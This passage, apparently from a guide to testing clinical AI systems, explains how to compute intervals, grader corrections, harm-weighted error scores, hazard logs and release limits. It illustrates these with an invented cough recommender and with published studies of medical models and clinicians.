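The 30 runs are worth about 30 / 3.1 = 10 independent cases, so the Wilson interval widens from 42%–75% to 31%–83%. Because the correlation between runs of the same patient is about 0.51, even 1,000 runs of each patient would be worth only about 6 / 0.51 = 12 cases. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how consistent the system is, but a tester who wants a narrower interval has to add patients.

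The cluster bootstrap is another way to allow for repetition. A program draws patients at random, with replacement, until it has as many as in the original test, keeping all of each patient's runs together. It then calculates the rate, repeats both steps perhaps 1,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results. The FDA suggests bootstrap methods when a test has several observations per patient, and Ramaswamy and colleagues used a cluster bootstrap for ChatGPT Health.

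Neither method works well when a test has very few patients. The emergency row in the ChatGPT Health test came from two patients, so resampling them can produce only three under-triage rates: 16%, 52% and 88%. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, even the clustered standard error gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests, so the 31%–83% interval above is probably too narrow as well.

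### Counts from an automated grader

If a language model grades the answers, an ordinary confidence interval does not account for the grader's mistakes. Suppose the grader marks 100 of 1,000 answers as unsafe. The Wilson interval for the unsafe rate is 8% to 12%. Clinicians then check a random 100 of the 1,000 answers and find 14 unsafe, while the grader had marked only 9 of the same 100.

Arawjo recommends correcting for this with prediction-powered inference, which uses the checked answers to estimate the grader's bias. In its simplest form, the tester adds the difference found in the checked sample to the grader's overall rate:

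10% + (14% − 9%) = 15%

If the clinicians and the grader agreed that eight answers were unsafe, the interval for the corrected rate is roughly 10% to 20%. The corrected estimate of 15% is well outside the original interval, which was narrow only because its calculation assumed the grader made no errors. The 100 answers the clinicians reviewed would alone give an interval of 9% to 22%, so the grader's verdicts on the other 900 narrowed the interval slightly.

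This correction is still needed even when the grader agrees closely with clinicians. In Arawjo's simulations of yes-or-no scores, a higher kappa reduced the number of false findings but never eliminated them.

### When the clinic sees a different mix of patients

The cough table has 60% viral infections, 25% pneumonia and 15% heart failure. Suppose that a clinic sees 90%, 8% and 2%. Keeping the row rates and applying them to 1,000 clinic patients gives:

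| Correct answer | System: viral infection | System: pneumonia | System: heart failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral infection | 810 | 75 | 15 | 900 |
| Pneumonia | 13 | 64 | 3 | 80 |
| Heart failure | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 825 | 145 | 30 | 1,000 |

Precision falls from 68% to 44% (64/145) for pneumonia and from 82% to 40% for heart failure. Most patients given either label now have something else, usually a viral infection. Yet overall accuracy rises from 83% to 89%, because the clinic has more of the patients the system handles best.

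For a detector with only two answers, the calculation is:

precision = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Precision depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the problem. The NHS medication system had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 83.1%. In the study, 74% of patients had a problem and precision was 94.5%. If only 5% had one, with the same sensitivity and specificity, precision would be about 24%, so about three in four warnings would be false.

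This again assumes that the row rates carry over, and they may not if the clinic's patients have milder disease, more illnesses at once or less complete records. The NHS study's published counts imply that the system wrongly flagged 7 of the 22 problem-free patients who matched a safety indicator or resembled patients who did, and 5 of the 49 other problem-free patients. The specificity was therefore 68% in the first group and 90% in the second, so the overall 83.1% depends on how many complicated patients the researchers chose. The numbers are small, but they fit the study's finding that the system did worse on complicated patients.

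A tester should collect at least a modest random sample of cases from the clinic where staff will use the system, and compare the sample's row rates with those from the main test.

### Oversampling rare and dangerous cases

A random sample of 1,000 clinic patients would include only about 20 with heart failure. Testers can get a better estimate for that row by deliberately including more of them, and then weighting the results back to the clinic's mix. Each patient's weight is the condition's share in the clinic divided by its share in the test:

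| Condition | Share in clinic | Share in test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral infection | 90% | 60% | 1.50 |
| Pneumonia | 8% | 25% | 0.32 |
| Heart failure | 2% | 15% | 0.13 |

Multiplying every count in the cough table by its row's weight reproduces the clinic figures above, on a scale of 200 patients.

How the tester chose the cases determines which percentages need weighting. Choosing by correct answer, as here, leaves the row percentages intact but distorts precision and accuracy. If the tester chooses by the system's answer instead, the row percentages need weighting but precision does not. Normand and colleagues chose part of their sample this way, so they could read precision directly from the flagged patients but had to weight the flagged and cleared patients by their shares of the population to estimate sensitivity and specificity.

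Weighting can give a few cases a large influence on the estimate. After exclusions, the clinician reviewed 44 of the cleared patients and found no missed problems, which gave an estimated sensitivity of 100% for the population. By the rule of three, up to 7% of cleared patients could have a problem. Cleared patients make up over half of the population, so the true sensitivity could be as low as about 92%. The 98.2% limit from the full sample doesn't apply to this population.

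The counts can also leave out cases that a system declined to answer. CLIN-LLM, for example, passed 18% of its cases to an expert. The FDA warns that a system may look more accurate simply because it sets aside more of the difficult cases, and suggests recalculating the results with all of those cases counted as wrong. If the invented recommender had declined to answer for 40 more patients, this would lower its accuracy from 166/200 (83%) to 166/240 (69%). That is harsh if a doctor promptly sees those 40 patients, so a report should give both figures and the number of declined cases.

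Reviewers can look for such problems with QUADAS-3, a tool for judging studies of diagnostic accuracy that came out in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers draw a flow diagram for each study, then judge the risk of bias separately for every estimate they use. Judging each estimate separately suits confusion matrices because one study can give a sound sensitivity and a misleading precision.

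### Tables for subgroups

A system can do well on average and badly for one group of patients. The FDA recommends separate results by characteristics such as age, sex, race and severity of disease, and by clinical site and equipment. Every split makes the cells smaller. Suppose that the invented recommender found 9 of 12 heart failures in patients under 75 and 9 of 18 in older patients:

| Age | Found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
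|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 9 of 12 | 75% | 47% to 91% |
| 75 and over | 9 of 18 | 50% | 29% to 71% |

A gap of 25 points would be serious if it were real, but we can't tell from these counts whether it is. A suitable interval for the gap runs from 10 points in favour of the older patients to 51 points in favour of the younger ones. A tester would need about 350 patients with heart failure in each age group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 60% versus 70%.

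Unfairness can also go undetected when subgroups are small. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race on ChatGPT Health's advice, with under-triage in 17.0% of responses for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients. The data were compatible with anything from 8 percentage points less under-triage for Black patients to 14 points more, which the researchers say rules out firm conclusions about fairness. For very small cells, it may be better to print only the counts. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

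### Searching many cells for a pattern

A 24-condition table has 552 error cells. Splitting it by sex and three age groups raises that to 3,312, and some will look alarming by chance. Even with only 20 independent comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance of at least one false finding.

The dengue errors in the 24-condition symptom test show how much searching the whole table raises the chance of finding a cluster of errors. If the wrong answers fell at random, dengue would have about a 0.08% chance of receiving four or more. But nobody had singled out dengue before seeing the table, so the relevant figure is the chance that at least one condition would receive that many. That chance is the 2% given earlier, about 24 times as high as the figure for dengue alone.

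One remedy is to make the threshold stricter. Holm's method ranks the p-values of k comparisons from smallest to largest. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference.) The smallest must be below 0.05/k, the next below 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, and the tester stops at the first that fails. Ramaswamy and colleagues chose eight comparisons in advance and applied this correction. Only the effect of a friend's or relative's remark remained significant.

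Stricter thresholds also make it easier to miss a real danger. In a safety test, it is often better to name a few dangerous cells beforehand and analyse those fully. The tester can then treat anything else that stands out as a lead and collect new cases to check it, since the cases that suggested a pattern can't also confirm it.

### Comparing two versions on the same patients

Suppose developers update the invented recommender and run both versions on the same 200 patients. The number correct rises from 166 (83%) to 178 (89%). Because both versions had the same easy and difficult cases, comparing their results patient by patient removes much of the noise. A test that treats the results as coming from two separate groups of patients ignores this pairing and gives a p-value of 0.08, which is weak evidence of improvement. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial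 Imaging* describes QUADAS-C, a companion tool for studies that compare tests, which includes questions about whether the comparison was paired or randomised.

McNemar's test uses only the patients on whom the versions differ:

| Condition | Both right | Only old right | Only new right | Both wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral infection | 107 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 120 |
| Pneumonia | 39 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
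| Heart failure | 12 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 30 |
| Total | 158 | 8 | 20 | 14 | 200 |

If the versions were equally good, the 28 patients in the two middle columns should split about evenly. With b patients in one column and c in the other, the test statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (20 − 8)² / 28 = 5.1

This corresponds to a p-value of 0.02. For small tests, Arawjo recommends the "mid-p" version, which calculates the chance of such a split directly and counts half the probability of the observed split. Here it also gives 0.02. The improvement in accuracy is probably real, with an interval of about 1 to 11 percentage points.

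In the heart failure row, by contrast, sensitivity fell from 60% to 43%, because the new version missed six patients whom the old one had diagnosed correctly and caught only one whom the old one had missed. The mid-p value for this row is 0.07, above the usual threshold, so a developer might report "no significant change". But with only seven patients whose results differed between versions, the test could easily have missed a real decline. If 60 patients with heart failure showed the same pattern, with 12 lost and two gained, the p-value would be 0.007. The developers should therefore test both versions on more patients with heart failure before replacing the old one.

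## Weighing errors by the harm they could cause

The updated version of the invented recommender got 12 more patients right than the old one but missed five more heart failures. Whether that makes it safer depends on how much worse a missed heart failure is than, say, a needless antibiotic. Harm weights put numbers on this judgment. The tester gives each error cell a weight, multiplies it by the cell's count, adds up the results and divides by the number of cases:

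expected harm per case = Σ (count × weight) / number of cases

Correct answers have a weight of zero. For the old version's cough table, suppose that a needless course of antibiotics has a weight of 1 and the other weights, all invented, are relative to that:

| Error | Cases | Weight | Harm | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure called pneumonia | 9 | 10 | 90 | 47% |
| Pneumonia called viral | 8 | 6 | 48 | 25% |
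| Heart failure called viral | 3 | 10 | 30 | 16% |
| Viral called pneumonia | 10 | 1 | 10 | 5% |
| Pneumonia called heart failure | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4% |
| Viral called heart failure | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2% |
| Total | 34 | | 190 | |

Expected harm is 190 / 200 = 0.95 per case. The most common error, misclassifying a viral infection as pneumonia, accounts for only 5% of the total harm, while misclassifying heart failure as pneumonia accounts for 47% despite occurring in one fewer case. Most of the total comes from 12 patients, so the 95% interval is wide, roughly 0.6 to 1.3.

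Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, calls this measure expected cost and shows that accuracy is a special case of it. If every error has a weight of 1, the expected cost is the error rate, here 17%.

Ferrer also suggests dividing the result by the score of the best system that gives everyone the same answer. With these weights, the best single answer is "pneumonia", which would cause 120 needless courses of antibiotics and 30 missed heart failures, an average harm of 2.10 per case. The recommender causes 45% as much harm. A figure above 100% would mean patients would be better off if the system ignored their symptoms.

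Expected harm also depends on the mix of patients. In the clinic where 90% of coughs are viral and 2% are heart failure, the same row rates give an expected harm of 0.27 per case. Mistaking heart failure for pneumonia causes 22% of that harm, less than needless antibiotics (27%) or mistaking pneumonia for a viral cough (28%).

### Changing the weights

Nobody can measure these weights exactly, so the tester should try others and see which conclusions change. These are the shares of harm from the three largest cells in the cough table:

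| Weights | Heart failure called pneumonia | Pneumonia called viral | Viral called pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 47% | 25% | 5% |
| All errors equal | 26% | 24% | 29% |
| Needless antibiotics raised from 1 to 5 | 39% | 21% | 22% |
| Missed heart failure lowered to 6, pneumonia called viral raised to 10 | 31% | 46% | 6% |

Mistaking heart failure for pneumonia causes more total harm than prescribing needless antibiotics if each such error is weighted at least 1.12 times as heavily, and few doctors would dispute that weighting. It also causes more total harm than mistaking pneumonia for a viral infection, but this ranking is less secure, because it would no longer hold if doctors considered the missed pneumonia just 13% worse.

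The new version missed 17 heart failures and made three errors on pneumonia and two on viral infections. Its total harm is between 184 and 192, depending on which wrong labels it gave, compared with 190 for the old version. Expected harm hardly changed, even though accuracy rose. The new version is better if a missed heart failure has a weight below about 10 and worse if the weight is above about 11. Reporting this break-even point lets readers decide for themselves how much weight a missed heart failure should have.

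### Harm scales

Clinicians usually rate errors on a published scale before anyone assigns numbers. WHO's *International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009) has five degrees of harm:

- **None:** no symptoms, and no treatment needed.
- **Mild:** mild symptoms or short-lived harm that needs little more than extra observation or minor treatment.
- **Moderate:** harm that needs further treatment or a longer hospital stay, or that causes long-term loss of function.
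- **Severe:** harm that needs life-saving or major treatment, shortens life or causes major permanent damage.
- **Death:** the incident probably caused death or brought it forward in the short term.

For drug errors, many hospitals and researchers use an index from an American council on medication errors, NCC MERP (2022). It has nine categories:

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error |
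| B | An error that did not reach the patient |
| C | Reached the patient without harm |
| D | Needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it |
| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | Temporary harm that led to or prolonged a hospital stay |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | Treatment needed to keep the patient alive |
| I | May have contributed to death |

The category letters are hard to convert into weights. Categories A to D mostly record whether an error happened and reached the patient, and a patient in category H may recover fully, while one in category G is permanently harmed.

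Both scales describe what happened to a patient, but when a recommender is tested on vignettes or old records, nobody has followed its advice, so reviewers have to rate potential harm. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, the plan for a study of hospital drips, adapts the NCC MERP index to rate the harm an error would probably have caused if nobody had stopped it. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points to Dean and Barber's scale for cases where the outcome is unknown.

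*Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients* describes a procedure that a tester could copy. Three senior neonatologists from other hospitals rated each error separately, without knowing what had happened to the child. They assumed that every error had reached the patient, so they did not use categories A and B. A rating was accepted if at least two of the three chose it.

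The severity of a harm is separate from its likelihood, since two errors could both be fatal but with very different probabilities. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) rates each on its own seven-point scale. Multiplying the two scores would not give expected harm, because a likelihood score of 6 does not mean twice the probability of a 3. To weight errors by expected harm, the raters would have to estimate actual probabilities.

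### How well raters agree

In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), 101 people from hospitals and other users of an error-reporting system used the NCC MERP index to classify 27 scenarios. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.61, and it rose to 0.74 when the researchers merged the nine categories into six. Training may improve agreement more than finer categories do. Pharmacists in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* practised on the same records and discussed their differences until kappa for severity was at least 0.76, and a year later it was 1.0.

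Reviewers can agree that an answer is wrong and still disagree about how much harm it would do. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), agreement between reviewers (kappa) was 0.86 for accuracy but only 0.37 for severity of harm. Language models have a similar problem. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026), three language models rated the risk in answers to patients. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.71 for the severity of dosage statements but only 0.19 and 0.31 for the two categories that depended most on clinical judgment.

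The weights also depend on how disagreements between raters are settled. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians rated 114 harmful or potentially harmful next steps on the WHO scale. They agreed on 78.1%, with a kappa of 0.72, and the researchers used the more severe rating for the rest. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions in 100 cases. An error counted as severe only if all three rated it severe, and was otherwise lowered to moderate. An error that split the raters between "severe" and "moderate" would therefore be severe under the first rule and moderate under the second. A tester can calculate expected harm under both rules to see how much the choice matters.

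### Harm that gets past a clinician

These ratings, like those in the NHS medication study, assume that someone follows the system's advice. If a doctor checks the advice first, some errors never reach the patient. WHO calls these near misses. To estimate the remaining harm, the tester multiplies each cell's harm by the share of its errors that the doctor fails to catch.

Suppose the doctor catches two thirds of the heart failure cases misdiagnosed as viral, because a breathless patient with swollen legs clearly has more than a cold, but only one third of those misdiagnosed as pneumonia, and half of all other errors. The harm falls from 190 to 10 + 60 + 35 = 105, or 0.53 per case. The share due to heart failure misdiagnosed as pneumonia rises from 47% to 57%, because plausible errors are harder to catch.

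Omissions are hard to catch for another reason, which is that the doctor has to notice something that isn't there. The NCC MERP index specifies that an omission does reach the patient. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, following the AI systems' advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. (Doing nothing at all could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than no care.)

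Checking a system's advice can also remove good recommendations. Wu and colleagues had 101 physicians each write two care plans without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked, in a randomised order. Plans scored better when the physicians had access to AI, but they often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had included everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than the ones they actually wrote and higher than GPT-5.4's. The study scored written plans, so it can't show how many patients would have been harmed.

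The catch rates also assume that the doctor and the system make errors independently. Lopez and colleagues gave models a case along with a clinician's mistaken reasoning and told them to do their own analysis. GPT-4o still repeated 77.8% of the clinician's potentially fatal next steps, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9%. A doctor who shares a mistaken plan with the system may take its agreement as independent support. Catch rates should therefore come from tests in which doctors use the system as they would in practice.

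### ChatGPT and intensive care physicians

Gulen, Gözden and colleagues (2026), in *Structural error asymmetry and harm-weighted analysis of ChatGPT versus ICU Physicians*, applied harm weights to a real comparison involving arterial blood gas tests, which show whether a patient's blood is too acidic or too alkaline. The cause can be metabolic, as in kidney failure, or respiratory, when a patient breathes too little or too much. In a mixed disorder, two problems occur at once and can partly cancel out, so the blood's acidity may look almost normal in a very sick patient.

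The study included 50 consecutive adults in a Turkish intensive care unit in August and September 2025, with one test from each. Three physicians with 6, 12 and 20 years of intensive care experience made the initial interpretations. GPT-4o received a standard summary of each case, including the test results, other laboratory values and ventilator settings. An expert panel, blinded to the physicians' and GPT-4o's interpretations, set the reference answers. The researchers sorted all interpretations into six categories: normal, mixed and four single disorders. The panel found mixed disorders in 24 patients, a single disorder in 21 and normal results in five.

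The physicians got 41 of 50 right (82%) and ChatGPT 36 (72%), with kappas of 0.73 and 0.63 against the reference. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.27, so the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The published confusion matrices put the panel's answers in the columns, so the row percentages on their diagonals are precisions. Merging the categories and putting the panel's answers first gives these counts for the two matrices:

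| Correct answer | Answer given | Physicians | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Mixed | 23 | 15 |
| Mixed | Single disorder | 1 | 5 |
| Mixed | Normal | 0 | 4 |
| Single or normal | Correct category | 18 | 21 |
| Single or normal | Mixed | 7 | 3 |
| Single or normal | Another wrong category | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 50 | 50 |

Seven of the physicians' nine errors made a case look more complicated than it was. Nine of ChatGPT's 14 made it look simpler, and in four of those it called a mixed disorder normal. Gulen and colleagues call this false reassurance, because it could delay treatment.

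The researchers decided in advance to give false reassurance the highest harm weight, mistaking a mixed disorder for a single one the next highest, and confusing similar categories the lowest. The mean harm score was 0.184 for ChatGPT and 0.064 for the physicians, a difference of 0.12 (95% interval 0.032 to 0.220, p = 0.026).

The main text does not give the weights' values, but the direction of the result hardly depends on them. Subtracting one column of errors from the other shows that ChatGPT has the higher score unless labelling a simpler case as mixed is weighted more heavily than the two ways of missing a mixed disorder combined, which would be hard to defend in intensive care. The size of the gap and its p-value do depend on the weights.

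The finding that ChatGPT missed more mixed disorders is also fairly firm. The mid-p version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.01 or less, whichever patients the two had in common. The evidence on false reassurance alone is weaker. Four cases against none gives a mid-p value of 0.06, and the interval for ChatGPT's rate of 4 in 24 runs from 7% to 36%. The study comes from one hospital, and GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, so it is weak evidence of how current systems would do.

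### Can harms be added up?

One objection to harm weights is that they are arbitrary. *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) points out that setting them is difficult and subjective, and that a clinician and a patient might choose differently. It also gives the main reply, that leaving the weights out doesn't avoid the problem. Accuracy treats a missed heart failure and a needless antibiotic as equally bad, and almost nobody believes they are. This shows that some unequal weights are better than equal ones, but it doesn't justify a particular weight, such as 10.

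Changing the weights can change which model ranks first. Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026) compared three models on 200 synthetic fever cases in *IyawoBench v2.0*, a test from the developer of a Nigerian triage system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first when the weights penalized missed emergencies very heavily, but Llama 3.1 8B ranked first when they penalized needless referrals heavily, even though it had downgraded 77 of 100 emergencies from "refer now" to "refer today".

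For a third, balanced set of weights, the paper reports that Llama 3.3 70B narrowly beat Claude, with an expected cost of 1.86 against 1.91. This appears to be a mistake, because the printed weights and error counts give between 0.91 and 1.00 for Llama and between 0.71 and 0.90 for Claude, which would put Claude ahead.

Wu and colleagues gave mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. They chose these weights because small changes to them barely affected the ranking of the AI systems. That stability is a good reason to trust the ranking, but it doesn't show that one severe error is as bad as 24 mild ones.

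The more serious objection is that adding harms up allows enough small gains to offset a death. In the new version of the recommender, five more missed heart failures add 50 to the total, and 17 fewer errors on pneumonia and viral infections subtract about as much. But the patients who benefit, for example by avoiding an antibiotic, are not the ones whose heart failure is missed.

Doshi takes the most severe rating in each answer instead of adding the ratings, on the grounds that severity levels have an order but no fixed distances between them. This works for a single answer but would be too crude for a whole test. Both versions of the recommender have a maximum of 10, and so would a version that missed one case of heart failure or all 30.

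Giving the worst error absolute priority doesn't work either. A program that diagnosed heart failure in every patient with a cough would never miss a case of it, but it would leave all 50 pneumonia patients without antibiotics and give 120 people with viral infections the wrong treatment. Its total harm would be 440, more than twice the recommender's. Some trade-off between errors is unavoidable, and adding up their harms at least makes it explicit.

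A better approach is to keep the sum but set separate limits on the cells for the most serious errors. A rule that a new version may not miss more heart failures than the old one would block this update, no matter how many antibiotic prescriptions it avoided. Llama 3.1 8B would also exceed any reasonable limit on emergencies rated as less urgent, regardless of the cost of referrals. The limits are also judgments, but they are easier to discuss than a total because a doctor or patient can picture what each one allows.

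Clinicians and patients should set both the weights and the limits before the test. The break-even point for the two versions lies between 9.6 and 11.2, so a developer who had already seen the results could make either version win by choosing a weight of 9 or 12, both of which would sound reasonable. One way to set the weights is to ask each group how many needless courses of antibiotics would be as bad as one missed heart failure. If the clinicians say 8 and the patients say 15, they favour different versions. The tester should then report both results, because averaging the answers to 11.5 would pick the old version and hide the disagreement.

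## Deciding whether the system can be released

To turn an error profile into a decision, the team copies each dangerous cell into a hazard log, a list with one row for every way the system could harm a patient. Each row gives the error's cause, how often it happened in the test, the upper end of its 95% interval and how much harm it could do. Part of the log for the invented recommender might look like this:

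| Hazard | Likely cause | Count | Upper limit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure called pneumonia | Key symptom missing or misread | 9 of 30 | 48% | Severe |
| Heart failure called viral | Not yet known | 3 of 30 | 26% | Severe |
| Pneumonia called viral | Shared symptoms | 8 of 50 | 29% | Severe |
| Apixaban left out in atrial fibrillation | Not yet known | 3 of 8 | 69% | Severe (stroke) |
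| Ramipril for a patient whose throat once swelled up on a similar drug | No check of past reactions | 0 of 12 | 24% | Death |

The last row belongs in the log even though the error never happened, because only 12 patients in the test had such a history.

### Setting limits before the test

The team writes down a limit for each hazard before it sees any results, and compares that limit with the upper end of the interval, not with the estimate. The limit is easier to judge as a number of patients. If a clinic sees 10,000 coughing patients a year and 2% have heart failure, a 5% limit on misclassifying heart failure as pneumonia allows up to ten patients a year to get the wrong treatment. Clinicians and patients can say whether ten is too many, and compare it with how many the clinic's doctors misdiagnose now.

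A single error should block release until the team has fixed its cause if the error could kill a patient and a simple check would prevent it. Examples are a tenfold overdose and a drug that has already caused the patient a severe reaction. Even if testing finds no such errors, the team should add fixed rules that block them whatever the model proposes.

The developers should not approve their own system. A clinician who treats the kind of patients the system is meant for should sign the decision and have the power to refuse it, after a pharmacist has reviewed the drug hazards and a statistician has reviewed the intervals. In Utah, where the Doctronic chatbot renews prescriptions, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the state's agreement with the company only after it was made. Five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the program at the time, Perrone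 reported in July. The state has since formed a joint working group with the board, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Remedy | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence for a group of patients or drugs | Restrict the scope | Whether those patients get care elsewhere |
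| A decisive fact is missing | Require it before the system answers | How many patients can't supply it |
| Wrong dose, interaction or past reaction | Add a fixed rule | False alarms |
| The conditions share their symptoms | Refer to a clinician | Delays, and the clinician's own errors |
| The system misreads symptoms or favours one answer | Retrain or adjust the model | Every cell in the table |

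In the NHS medication study, the system told a 39-year-old woman to start insulin when her record omitted her existing hospital prescription for it. A required question about hospital prescriptions would probably have prevented the error. Retraining on more patients with diabetes might not have, because the prescription would still have been missing from her record.

Retraining comes last in the table because it can change any answer the system gives, as in the update that missed more heart failures. A fixed rule affects only the cases that trigger it, so its side effects are easier to find. Warning clinicians to watch for an error is weaker than any of these remedies because it leaves the system unchanged and relies on them to remember the warning.

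Utah's program combines several remedies. In its reply to the licensing board, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) said that the system can't start new prescriptions or change treatment plans, and that it must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) also examines whether renewals should require access to the patient's health record.

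### One hazard from start to finish

Take the nine invented heart failure patients whom the recommender labelled as having pneumonia. Suppose that the team edits one symptom at a time, reruns the cases and finds these causes:

- Five descriptions included a sign of heart failure, such as sleeping in an armchair, and the system misread it or gave it no weight.
- Three patients had such a sign but mentioned it only when asked.
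- One patient had no symptom that separates the two conditions.

Retraining might help with the first five patients, but adding screening questions and a fixed rule would cover eight of the nine. Before answering "pneumonia", the system must ask about breathlessness when lying flat, swollen legs and past heart disease. If the patient answers yes to any of these, or can't answer, the rule stops the system from naming a drug and refers the patient to a clinician the same day. The ninth patient needs an examination or a test.

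The team has already set a limit of 5% for this hazard. With 200 fresh heart failure patients, the upper end of the interval stays below 5% only if the system makes at most three such errors. A system with a true error rate of 1% would pass 86% of the time.

The team runs both versions on 600 fresh cases, 200 for each condition. These are the invented counts before and after the change:

| Correct answer | System: viral infection | System: pneumonia | System: heart failure | Referred |
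|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral infection | 180 → 180 | 17 → 15 | 3 → 3 | 0 → 2 |
| Pneumonia | 32 → 32 | 160 → 124 | 8 → 8 | 0 → 36 |
| Heart failure | 20 → 20 | 60 → 3 | 120 → 120 | 0 → 57 |

The hazard passes with three errors and an upper limit of 4.3%. No error cell has a higher count than before, but 36 pneumonia patients who would have got an antibiotic at once now wait for a clinician, so delayed antibiotics become a new row in the hazard log.

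The system still can't be released. It labelled 20 of the 200 patients with heart failure as viral, as before, and that hazard also has a 5% limit. The new questions didn't help these patients because the system asks them only when its answer is "pneumonia". The team changes the system to ask every patient with a cough these questions, then tests it on another 200 patients with heart failure, because the first 200 influenced the design. The system labels two as pneumonia and two as viral, recognises heart failure in 121 and refers 75. Both hazards are now within their limits. Each new round gives an unsafe system another chance to pass by luck, so the team should report how many rounds it took.

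The system still recognises only about 60% of heart failure cases. The remedy sends most of the others to a clinician, so those patients' safety now depends on what the clinician does.

### The clinician's check is part of the system

A clinician can accept wrong advice by abandoning a correct diagnosis because the system gives a different one. The opposite error, overriding right advice, is keeping a wrong diagnosis when the system gives the correct one.

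An exchange about skin cancer gives figures for both. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024) reanalysed a study in which 109 doctors judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The doctors first worked alone, then judged the same lesions at least two weeks later with advice from an AI system that explained its answers.

| Doctor alone | AI advice | Kept the answer | Changed it |
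|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 795 | 58 |
| Wrong | Right | 160 | 199 |
| Right | Wrong | 82 | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 131 | 19 |

The doctors accepted wrong advice in 64 of 146 cases (44%) and overrode right advice in 160 of 359 (45%). Some of these changes probably had nothing to do with the advice, since the doctors also changed 7% of the correct answers that the AI agreed with. The explanations made little difference, as the doctors overrode right advice in 170 of the 359 cases without them.

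Accuracy was 66% for the doctors alone, 73% for the doctors with advice and 80% for the AI alone. The doctors with advice ended up with the right diagnosis in 101 of the 296 cases where the AI was wrong, about a third, but with the wrong diagnosis in 218 of the 1,212 cases where it was right. As a safety check, they added more errors than they removed.

The 15 best doctors made 26 errors alone and 38 with advice. Wies and colleagues take this as confirmation that the best clinicians lose accuracy when advised. However, they defined the best doctors as those who scored above the AI's 80.4%. If they used the doctors' unaided scores on these same lesions, some of the doctors were partly lucky the first time and would have done worse the second time even without advice.

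Lung cancer specialists were no better than other physicians at resisting wrong advice. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026), 20 physicians each predicted whether immunotherapy would control the disease in ten patients, first without an AI tool and then with it. Accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. The physicians adopted 74.5% of correct suggestions, but specialists also followed 72.2% of incorrect ones, compared with 63.6% for the other physicians. With only 200 assessments, the gap between the two groups may be due to chance. The similarity between 74.5% and 72.2% matters more because it suggests that specialists could barely tell good advice from bad.

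Agreement between the specialists and the other physicians also rose, from a kappa of 0.11 to 0.48. Part of the increase may come from both groups following the same tool, so a second reviewer who has seen the same advice may add less protection than you would expect from the higher kappa.

Doctors did better with advice than without it in both studies, which is a reason to use such systems. But if a release decision relies on clinicians to catch the system's errors, the team has to measure how many they catch. Suppose the invented recommender writes "possible pneumonia" in its referral notes, and clinicians then treat 15 of the 75 referred heart failure patients for pneumonia. Adding the two patients the system mislabelled makes 17 of 200, or 8.5%, which is over the limit that the software met on its own.

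A better note would list the symptoms, include a warning that nobody has ruled out heart failure, and leave out the system's guess. The clinician could write down a diagnosis before seeing any label. The team would then need to test the new note with clinicians working at their normal speed, because they may catch more errors when they have more time.

### Silent trials and the Nairobi study

In a silent trial, the system runs on real patients but staff can't see its answers. The tester later compares those answers with what happened to the patients. This tests the system on the clinic's own records and mix of patients without putting anyone at risk from bad advice. Local testing matters because a system can perform worse on a different group of patients. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the lung cancer tool scored 0.71 for predicting disease control on the main test set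 and 0.55 on patients from Chicago. Prelaj and colleagues are now running a silent trial in 2,000 patients and plan to follow it with a randomised trial.

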